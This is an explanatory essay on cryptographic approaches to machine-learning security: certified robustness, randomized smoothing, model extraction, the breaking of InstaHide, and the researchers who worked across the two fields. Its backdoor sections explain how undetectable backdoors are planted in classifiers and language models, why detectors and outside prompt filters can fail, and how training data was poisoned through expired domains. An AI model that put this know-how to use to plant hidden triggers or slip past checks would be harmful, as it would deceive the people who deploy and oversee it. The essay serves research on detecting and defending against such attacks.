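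Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced this restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In their task, as Degwekar and colleagues describe it, examples with label 0 are a 0 followed by the generator's output, and examples with label 1 are a 1 followed by random bits. Ordinary learning is trivial because the first bit is the label. But an attacker can set that bit to 0, and then the classifier has to distinguish the generator's output from random bits. Someone with a secret key can do this, so a robust classifier exists. Learning one without the key would mean breaking the generator, and that is as hard as factoring large numbers.

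Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that this robust classifier is fast only if the attacker flips a small, fixed number of bits, because it must try every possible set of flips. They added error-correcting codes, which recover a message after some of its bits have changed. This gave them a task with a fast classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits but is infeasible to learn. Their construction requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also built tasks of the second kind on the list, where every robust classifier is too slow to use.

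These tasks look nothing like image recognition, since photographs don't come with an encrypted copy of their label. The team argued that this difference might matter because they had also proved the converse, that any task with a fast robust classifier that is infeasible to learn can be turned into a one-way function. They would be very surprised if classifying pictures could be used to build cryptography, so they suggested, optimistically, that a fast learning algorithm for natural tasks exists and nobody has found it yet.

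That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of "infeasible", under which a single fast attacker must make every classifier that can be learned in a reasonable time do no better than guessing. If 99% robust accuracy were possible on photographs but every fast training method stopped at 75%, the converse would not apply, although an engineer would still consider the problem unsolved.

### From privacy to certified predictions

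Certified robustness, a more modest goal than a theorem about all learners, means proving for one model and one input that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the model's answer. This is easy for a linear classifier, because the distance from the input to the decision boundary is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$. It is harder for neural networks, whose boundaries are far more complicated.

One solution came from privacy research. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Differential privacy limits how much a changed record can affect the distribution of an output. If the classifier adds suitable noise each time it labels an image, the same limit applies to a changed pixel. Let $A_k(x)$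 be the noisy score for label $k$, between 0 and 1. For every change $\alpha$ up to the chosen size,

$$\mathbb E[A_k(x)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E[A_k(x+\alpha)]+\delta.$$

The leading label $k$ is therefore safe if

$$\mathbb E[A_k(x)]>e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb E[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, a runner-up with an average score of 0.2 makes the right-hand side about 0.57, so a leading score of 0.8 would be enough for a certificate.

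The guarantee holds whatever computation follows, so designers can add the noise early and make the rest of the network as complex as they like. The team put a small noisy network in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and certified correct answers for 60% of the images against changes of up to 0.1 in the $L_2$ norm. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. A change of that size in the $L_2$ norm could move a single colour value by about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

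### Randomised smoothing

The privacy argument gives a smaller safe distance than the noise really provides. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, published at ICML, found the exact distance without using differential privacy. Their smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that an ordinary classifier $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

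$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\bigl[f(x+\eta)=c\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the next has probability $p_B$, then $g$ keeps its answer for every change with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and $f$ gives the top label 99% of the time, so the runner-up has at most 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.326$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.326$, the radius is $0.5\times2.326\approx1.16$. For the same noise and probabilities, the condition from Lecuyer's team certifies a radius of at most 0.28.

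The formula reverses the earlier calculation, which used a linear classifier's error rate under noise to find the distance to its boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that a linear classifier is the easiest to attack of all classifiers with the same error rate under noise. The radius is therefore valid for every $f$, and nobody can prove a larger one from these probabilities alone, because $f$ might be linear.

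No one can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates them:

1. Train $f$ on images with added noise, since it will have to label such images later.
2. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
3. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
4. From the count, compute a value $p$ that the true probability exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
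5. If $p$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, return no answer.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, $p$ is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. The classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% for the one that did best at 3.0.

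A certificate guarantees that a model's answer will not change within a given radius, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and certifies at that radius. The guarantee also covers only small changes. An $L_2$ radius of 1.16 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees safety against changes of about 5/255 in every colour value, less than the usual 8/255. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than one brightness level per value. The method gives no useful guarantee against rotations.

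Later work adapted the idea to other threats. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses it to certify predictions against an attacker who changes labels in the training data.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Many recent methods run each noisy copy of the image through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that this works less well at large radii, because the diffusion model misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. It proposed training the classifier on the worst of these errors. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used differential privacy again, this time to account for a denoising process that adapts to the image.

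Other researchers build networks whose scores provably cannot change quickly. If each score can change by at most 1 when the image moves by a distance of 1, a gap of 1 between the top two scores guarantees the label within a radius of 0.5. These certificates need no random sampling and have no chance of failure. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled this approach to networks with more than a billion parameters. It reports better results than earlier networks of this type on every measure except the largest radius tested on CIFAR-10, where a 2022 network called AOL does better.

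| Method | Images | $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.1 | 60% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% |
| HyCAS (2026) | ImageNet | 2.0 | 24.8% |
| AOL (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 49.0% |
| HyCAS (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| GENELLIPS (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 78.2% |
| GENELLIPS (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40.5% |

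The HyCAS figures come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) and the GENELLIPS figures from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). Both teams tested their own methods, and other methods may have done better at the same radii. GENELLIPS's 78.2% is so far above the other CIFAR-10 results that it needs an independent check. The method relies on a pretrained network's features forming roughly Gaussian clusters, which smoothing doesn't require. On ImageNet, GENELLIPS still trails methods that use diffusion models.

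*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracy for standard network designs by an average of 0.37 percentage points under the $L_\infty$ limits that most attack research uses. A specialised design called SortNet still does better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Larger networks alone may not bring much improvement. When the LipNeXt team enlarged its network further, accuracy on unaltered images kept rising but certified accuracy fell. The team attributes this to overfitting on too small a training set, the obstacle Schmidt and colleagues identified in 2018.

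## Cryptographers enter the field

The theorists who tied robust learning to the difficulty of factoring used a method from cryptography. A cryptographer first defines what the attacker may do and what counts as winning. For example, a digital signature scheme lets one person sign messages with a secret key and everyone else check them with a public key. The attacker sees the public key and may ask for signatures on any messages. She wins if she can then sign a new message herself.

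The cryptographer next states an assumption, such as that one-way functions exist, and proves by reduction that the scheme is secure if the assumption holds. The reduction shows how to turn any program that forges signatures into one that inverts the one-way function, so if the function can't be inverted, the signatures can't be forged.

Some widely used ciphers, such as AES, have no proof of this kind. Their designers keep them simple and publish them so that other people can try to break them, and a published break counts as a contribution in its own right. A scheme usually also has a security parameter, such as key length. Lengthening the key adds little work for honest users but multiplies the attacker's work, which is how cryptographers reach the $2^{-128}$ that Evans quoted.

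Both halves of the method, proofs and breaks, have produced results about neural networks.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

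The bank wants to know whether it has received an honest classifier $h$ or a backdoored one $\tilde h$. Let $D$ be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr|$$

is negligibly small. The definition has a black-box version and a stronger white-box version, in which $D$ can also read the weights.

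Goldwasser's team proved that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. The bank could trigger the backdoor only by forging a signature. Seeing other people's doctored applications would not help it make a new one, because old signatures do not help a forger.

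Someone who reads the model's code may notice that it checks signatures. For white-box access, the team therefore needed a different construction, and it works only for particular kinds of network. One kind computes features of the form $\cos(2\pi(g\cdot x+b))$, where $g$ is a list of random weights and $b$ a random number, and takes the sign of a weighted sum of these features as its label. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret $k$ and draws each $g$ so that $g\cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every angle by half a turn:

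$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(g\cdot(x+k)+b)\bigr)\approx\cos\bigl(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)+\pi\bigr)=-\cos\bigl(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\bigr).$$

Every feature changes sign, so the label does too. To anyone without $k$, the weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise. Anyone who could tell the difference could also solve a problem about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems. The team gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative weighted inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof for these networks assumes that nobody can quickly find a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

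In both constructions, the trainer can run the exact algorithm the bank asked for on the exact data it supplied, and tamper only with the random numbers. But the secret change is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other application.

### What a test from outside can establish

Suppose some ideal training algorithm always produced a classifier with no adversarial examples. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that classifier, every input to the altered version has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can distinguish the two classifiers. Athalye's team had warned that a better attack might always break a defence that had survived the known ones. With an undetectable backdoor, even the best efficient attack would find no adversarial examples unless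 it also broke the cryptography behind the backdoor.

The white-box result also limits certification. A sound certification method never certifies a backdoored network as robust. If it certified the honest network, it would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore almost always fail to certify the honest network as well, at least for the kinds of network that the construction covers.

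Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies the user's smoothed classifier, not the one the company delivered. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a version of it neutralises backdoors whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

The bank might also try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model further, but the team proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The bank might demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the right training algorithm, but this would help only if the proof also covered the random numbers the algorithm used, for instance because the bank had supplied them.

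In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that there is a contrived language model whose harmful prompts no outside filter can recognise if the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see its internals. The proof assumes that there are puzzles nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

### Constructed networks and ordinary ones

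The white-box backdoors of 2022 apply to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, which few people would deploy. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the secret key is useful. Anyone can already find adversarial examples for ordinary networks, so the key is valuable only if it gives its owner more than that. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

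Cryptographers have since extended the white-box result to more realistic networks, but each extension has limitations. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers neural networks in general, but it assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that two programs with the same behaviour look alike. Known methods are far too slow for practical use. The honest networks must also contain scrambled circuits, so a buyer could tell them apart from ordinary networks.

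Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks that meet three conditions. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The trainer's key is a vector $z$ such that $x$ and $x+z$ look different but produce almost the same output. Such a pair is the reverse of the usual adversarial example and could be used to pass one object off as another. Without the key, finding any such pair is infeasible under standard assumptions.

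Even a detector with unlimited computing power could not do much better than guessing. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values, the detector's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 inputs to 100 values gives a bound of 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses its inputs heavily. The same key also has a legitimate use, since a trainer could reveal it to prove that she made the model.

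*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies the networks most like those people download. Its method adds a faint pattern to some weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier, then covers the pattern with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

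Their theorem compares the backdoored network with a version of the original that has the same noise but no backdoor, not with a network straight out of training. Choudhary's team argues that a fair detector should not reject the noisy version, because it gives the same answers as the original. But a cautious buyer could still refuse any model whose weights look noisy, even if that is unfair. The attack also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 points, which a buyer might notice if the seller had published the original figures.

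All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only contribute training data is much more limited. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the model can learn the rule only from the labels of the poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the training algorithm has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

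Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but did no better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a lattice problem. The result doesn't show how a defender would get examples of the trigger, and an attacker who uses the trigger rarely may leave very few.

The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for every network and every attacker. They leave open whether detectors could work well on models trained in the usual way. None of the papers reports finding a cryptographic backdoor in a model that was in use.

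### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to remove a backdoor even when it is impossible to detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose that a program is meant to add and subtract numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$ safely:

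1. Choose a random number $u$.
2. Ask the program for $x+u$ and for $y-u$.
3. Ask it to add the two results, which cancels $u$.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

In each round, the user asks the program three questions about random-looking numbers, without needing to know which inputs it gets wrong. Each answer is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right in at least 55% of rounds, and the majority result over repeated rounds is soon the correct sum.

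The same method works for a classifier if the true labels have enough structure. If they follow a linear function, for example, the user can compute the value at one point from the values at random other points. The user therefore never asks the classifier about the particular tax return for which an attacker may have prepared an answer. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only at points close to the input, and a dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers at all of those points without lowering its overall accuracy.

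The 2024 proofs cover labels that are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. These assumptions concern the world rather than the model, so the proofs hold even if the model was built maliciously. Photographs are harder to cover because nobody knows a rule that gives the label of one picture from the labels of randomly chosen others. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

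### A neural network as a cipher

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that model extraction through queries works on several kinds of model. The easiest is logistic regression, which reports a probability $p$ with

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b.$$

Each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A classifier for 784-pixel images of digits has 785 unknowns, so 785 well-chosen queries are enough. For more complicated models, researchers usually wanted a copy that did the same job about as well but didn't need to match every answer.

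*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) argues that extracting an exact copy of a neural network is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. A block cipher alternates linear steps with simple nonlinear ones and depends on a secret key. A neural network has the same structure, with its parameters in place of the key. Someone who chooses inputs and studies the outputs is carrying out what cryptographers call a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers took decades to learn to design ciphers that resist such attacks, but nobody designs neural networks to resist them.

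Networks also have a weakness that ciphers lack. In a good cipher, changing one bit of the input disturbs the whole computation. A network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves, until some neuron switches on or off and puts a kink in the graph of the output.

The kinks reveal the weights. Take a neuron with weights 2 and $-3$ on two inputs, and suppose that the network multiplies its output by 0.5. The attacker finds an input at which this neuron is just about to switch. She then measures the slope of the network's output on either side:

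- Along the first input, the slope changes by $0.5\times2=1$.
- Along the second, it changes by $0.5\times3=1.5$.
- Along both at once, it changes by $0.5\times|2-3|=0.5$. If the two weights had the same sign, it would change by 2.5.

The other neurons stay as they were, so their contributions are the same on both sides and cancel in the difference. She now knows that the weights are in the ratio 2 to $-3$. Their overall size doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But she can't yet tell whether the weights point along $(2,-3)$ or $(-2,3)$, which would make the neuron active on opposite sides of the kink. Once she has worked out the sign for every neuron in the layer, she can calculate the layer's outputs and start on the next layer.

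In 2020 Carlini's team extracted a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than one part in 33 million. The method worked on deeper networks only if they were small, because the team found each neuron's missing sign by trying every combination, and a layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations.

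*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle. The team included Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. Their method makes a small change to the input that affects one neuron strongly and the others weakly. If the neuron is on, the change passes through and moves the output, but if it is off, the neuron blocks the change. Repeating this at 200 points was usually enough to determine a neuron's sign. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, finding all the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment covered only this step and relied on the 2020 method for the rest.

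Most services don't report exact scores, though. In the hardest case, the attacker sees only a label, such as "dog" or "car", and so can't measure a slope. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), again with Shamir, used the shape of the boundary between two labels in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The boundary is flat except where a neuron switches, so an attacker who follows it until it bends finds the same kinks indirectly. The previous label-only attack had worked on networks with up to four hidden neurons.

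| Attack | What the attacker sees | Hidden neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact score | 128 in one layer | About 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact score | 60 in two layers | About 4,000 |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (signs only) | Exact scores | 2,048 in eight layers | About 1.2 million |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Label only | 832 in four layers | 935,370 |

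Both papers with Shamir claim that the work grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this for the label-only attack, which depends on observing every neuron switch on and off. In trained networks they found neurons that are almost always on, which Carlini's team had considered rare. An attacker needs more queries to catch such a neuron switched off in a deeper network, and the number can grow exponentially. Ignoring the neuron causes errors in the recovery of later layers. Ito and colleagues propose inferring the missing weights from the behaviour of the next layer, which gives a copy that is correct as long as those neurons stay on.

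These attacks are a long way from copying a commercial language model. The smallest models in Kaneko's experiments have about 7,000 times as many parameters as the largest network that anyone in the table extracted from labels. The attacks also work only if the attacker knows the network's architecture and can send it any input, and if its neurons have sharp kinks. Cryptographers are working on attacks that don't require knowing the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) both address this problem, the second for the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

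### InstaHide

Cryptographic standards caused the most friction when machine learning researchers proposed methods that resembled encryption. Hospitals that want to train a model together may not be allowed to share their patients' scans. In 2020 Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora presented InstaHide at ICML as a way to disguise such images while still letting a network train on them.

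InstaHide encodes an image by blending it with a few others, some private and some from a large public collection, in random proportions. It blends the labels in the same proportions. It then scales the pixels to lie between $-1$ and 1 and flips the sign of each at random. The encoded images look like noise to a person. Training on them took hardly any extra time, and a network could still reach about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas differential privacy lowered accuracy much more.

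The designers conjectured that recovering information about the private images could take about $N^{k-2}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of public images and $k$ the number of images in each blend. With 10 million public images and blends of six, that would be $10^{28}$ steps. They also published a challenge to recover 100 private images, each encoded 50 times.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved it within about a week. They presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. Their main attack had two steps:

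1. Train a neural network to recognise when two encodings contain the same private image, and use it to sort the 5,000 encodings into groups.
2. Use gradient descent to find the 100 images that best explain all the groups together.

Neither step searches through the public images, so the estimate of $10^{28}$ didn't apply. The attack took about half a day on one graphics processor, which would have cost less than $20 to rent. The recovered images were recognisable but had blurred areas and wrong colours.

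A second attack recovered the images exactly. The challenge's software had chosen the signs with an ordinary random number generator, which is predictable to anyone who finds its starting value. Trying the possible values took roughly 100 hours of processor time and cost about $4. The designers could correct this mistake in the software.

The paper also proved that no scheme of this type can be private in the strong sense if people can use the encoded data to learn two different functions. Strong privacy requires that an attacker be unable to tell encodings apart.

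About a month after the attack became public, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Carlini (2020) called the award "a grave error" in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*. He first wrote that the designers had not withdrawn their entry, and later added that they had told the prize committee about the attack before it decided. That December, Schultz (2020) still described InstaHide in a Princeton news article, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*, as a method that might let computers learn from people's data without compromising their privacy.

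Carlini praised the first author's writing, experiments and code. His complaint was that the paper said InstaHide was private without defining privacy, so nobody could show that the claim was false until the challenge appeared four months later. He had further objections:

- InstaHide has no security parameter. When somebody breaks a short RSA key, users can choose a longer one, but InstaHide's users had nothing similar to adjust.
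- The paper proved that some set of images would be hard to recover. A user needs to know that her own images are. Differential privacy makes its promise for every dataset.
- Flipping signs at random hides nothing except the signs. InstaHide could have published each pixel's absolute value and revealed exactly as much. Carlini did this to a photograph of a cat, and it was still obviously a cat.

He thought the designers had included the sign flips because they resemble the one-time pad, a provably unbreakable cipher. The flips also made the second attack possible, since taking absolute values instead would have permanently erased the signs.

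The designers replied that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", which also lacks a complete proof of security. They wanted light protection for devices that could not run anything stronger, and thought that an attack needing hours on powerful hardware was not yet worth the effort. They also said that they had deliberately made the challenge hard for InstaHide to withstand. In practice, an eavesdropper might see only the gradients computed from the encodings. A network first trained on public images might need only ten encodings of each private image, and by the designers' account the attackers conceded that their method would probably fail with so few. The designers added that companies using differential privacy often add so little noise that the proof guarantees almost nothing.

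That last criticism is fair, as the figures for $\varepsilon=8$ show. It is also reasonable to want protection that takes little computing and stops some attackers. Cryptographers can work with a modest claim, as long as it specifies what the attacker sees and how much work she must do. The designers could have promised, for instance, that ten encodings of each image would withstand a thousand hours of computing. Others could then have tested the promise, and a hospital could have decided whether it was enough. Carlini's charge that the paper offered nothing refutable is slightly too strong, because the conjecture about $N^{k-2}$ included a number. But the conjecture evidently didn't account for an attacker who compares many encodings of the same image, and the designers set out narrower conditions only after the attack.

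They were right that a variant could escape the attack. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found that varying the private images before encoding them, a routine step in training image classifiers, defeated the attack. The paper then introduced a new attack that broke this variant of InstaHide too.

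## Researchers who moved between the fields

While working at Google Brain, a machine learning laboratory, Carlini complained that InstaHide had no security parameter. He was judging a machine learning paper by rules he had learned in a security group. Other people who trained in one field and took jobs in the other also brought methods with them. Methods spread through internships, joint papers and shared software too.

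### From security groups to Google Brain

Carlini completed his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 under David Wagner, the security researcher with whom he had broken defensive distillation. He then worked at Google for seven years before leaving for Anthropic in March 2025, according to his *Career Update* (2025).

Besides adaptive attacks, Carlini brought the habit of looking for the easiest way to attack a system. On his home page, *Nicholas Carlini*, he describes an attack on the image collections that people use to train large models. It needed no gradients and no access to a model. Such a collection can be just a list of web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the domains had expired, so Carlini bought them. This gave him and his colleagues control of 0.01% of each collection, or about 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million. He could have poisoned the training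 data of anyone who had downloaded one popular collection in the previous six months.

He has also carried ideas in the other direction. At CRYPTO, a cryptography conference, he began his talk on extracting neural networks by explaining what a fully connected neural network is. He has won six best paper awards, three at security conferences and three at ICML.

Papernot worked in McDaniel's security group at Penn State on a Google fellowship. He then spent a year at Google Brain before starting at Toronto in the autumn of 2019, according to a speaker biography from Applied Machine Learning Days. *Nicolas Papernot*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his chair, credits him and his collaborators with the first practical black-box attacks on deep neural networks. The claim would not hold for machine learning in general, because Biggio's group had already evaded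 PDF detectors in 2013 by attacking copies of them.

Papernot, who won a best paper award at ICLR for PATE, now helps select papers for conferences in both fields. The University of Toronto lists him as a programme committee member for three of the four leading security conferences and a reviewer for ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. According to his own page, *Nicolas Papernot*, he also co-founded SaTML and is programme co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy for 2026 and 2027.

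Tramèr wrote his thesis at Stanford under the cryptographer Boneh. He also spent a year at Google Brain before joining ETH Zurich, where he leads a laboratory, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*. As a student he published an attack on anonymous cryptocurrencies at USENIX Security and a method for running neural networks privately on trusted hardware at ICLR. In the cryptocurrency paper, as in his work on stealing models through queries and on breaking defences, he studies what an outsider can learn from a system that others rely on, or make it do.

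Anish Athalye, who led the study of nine ICLR defences, attacked neural networks in his free time while he was a doctoral student in systems, security and formal verification at MIT, according to a speaker biography, InfoconDB's *Anish Athalye*. One result was an object that people see as a turtle but a classifier labels a rifle. His thesis, *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024), is about proving that hardware and software don't leak secrets through the time they take to run. His influential work on adversarial examples was a side project, which supports Carlini's point that attacking a model takes little more than the ability to train one.

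### From algorithms and neuroscience

Aleksander Mądry, whose adversarial training held up best in Athalye's study, came from neither security nor machine learning. His publication list shows that he received his doctorate from MIT in 2011 with a thesis on graph algorithms and worked mostly on problems such as network flow until about 2017.

One of those subjects was the $k$-server problem. For example, a dispatcher with $k$ repair vans must send one to each call without knowing where the next call will come from. Theorists compare the distance her vans travel with the distance they would have travelled had she known every call in advance, using the worst possible sequence of calls. A researcher used to such guarantees would readily accept that accuracy on randomly chosen images is too weak a test. Adversarial training applies the same worst-case standard to changes in an image.

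Mądry made the move with some of his collaborators. Three of his four co-authors on the adversarial training paper, Dimitris Tsipras, Adrian Vladu and Ludwig Schmidt, also wrote papers on algorithms with him in 2017 or 2018. He also kept working on his old subject, and was still publishing on network flow in 2021.

Wieland Brendel, of Tübingen, studied physics and then earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris in 2014, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. He came to adversarial examples through a group that worked on both human and machine vision. Pictures that fool a network but not a person interest people who study brains for reasons unrelated to attackers.

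In 2020 Brendel and Mądry joined Tramèr and Carlini to break thirteen defences against adversarial examples. Their doctoral training was in neuroscience, algorithms and security, not machine learning (Tramèr was still finishing his), but they published the result at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Carlini had attributed such failures partly to how hard the task is for people trained in machine learning, which may help explain the group's mix of backgrounds.

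Some of these researchers write together repeatedly. ML Anthology's bibliography *Carlini, Nicholas* lists a 2023 ICLR paper by Carlini, Tramèr, Papernot and eight others on how models forget training examples, and another from the same conference that Carlini wrote with Wagner. Because a small group can produce many joint papers, anyone who counts such papers to measure how far the fields have merged should also count the people who wrote them.

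### CleverHans, a shared library

CleverHans is named after a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic but had actually learned to read its questioner's body language. Goodfellow used the story to explain how adversarial examples show that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) names Goodfellow and Papernot as the maintainers of CleverHans, a free library of attacks. It also lists two older libraries from the University of Cagliari, where Biggio and Roli worked. One implements attacks that flip labels in the training data of a support vector machine, a type of classifier. By 2017 most newcomers were training deep networks, for which CleverHans was designed.

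The library grew into a large joint project. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), which the team kept updating as it added attacks, lists 26 authors from 17 institutions. The contact addresses belong to Papernot and McDaniel at Penn State and to Goodfellow at Google. Papernot, Carlini and Fartash Faghri each appear under both a university and Google Brain, presumably because they had been interns at Google Brain. Papernot and Carlini began this joint work before finishing their doctorates in security.

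Researchers shared the code because homemade attacks make results impossible to compare, since a bug in one team's attack can make its model look stronger. Version 2.1.0 offered eleven attacks that users could run with the same few commands. They included the L-BFGS attack of 2013, Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method, Carlini and Wagner's attack, one from Papernot's group, and Mądry's projected gradient descent. A researcher could use methods from both communities without knowing which community each came from.

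The maintainers also raised the first part of the version number whenever fixing a bug in their code changed a published accuracy figure, so that readers would know not to compare results from before and after the fix.

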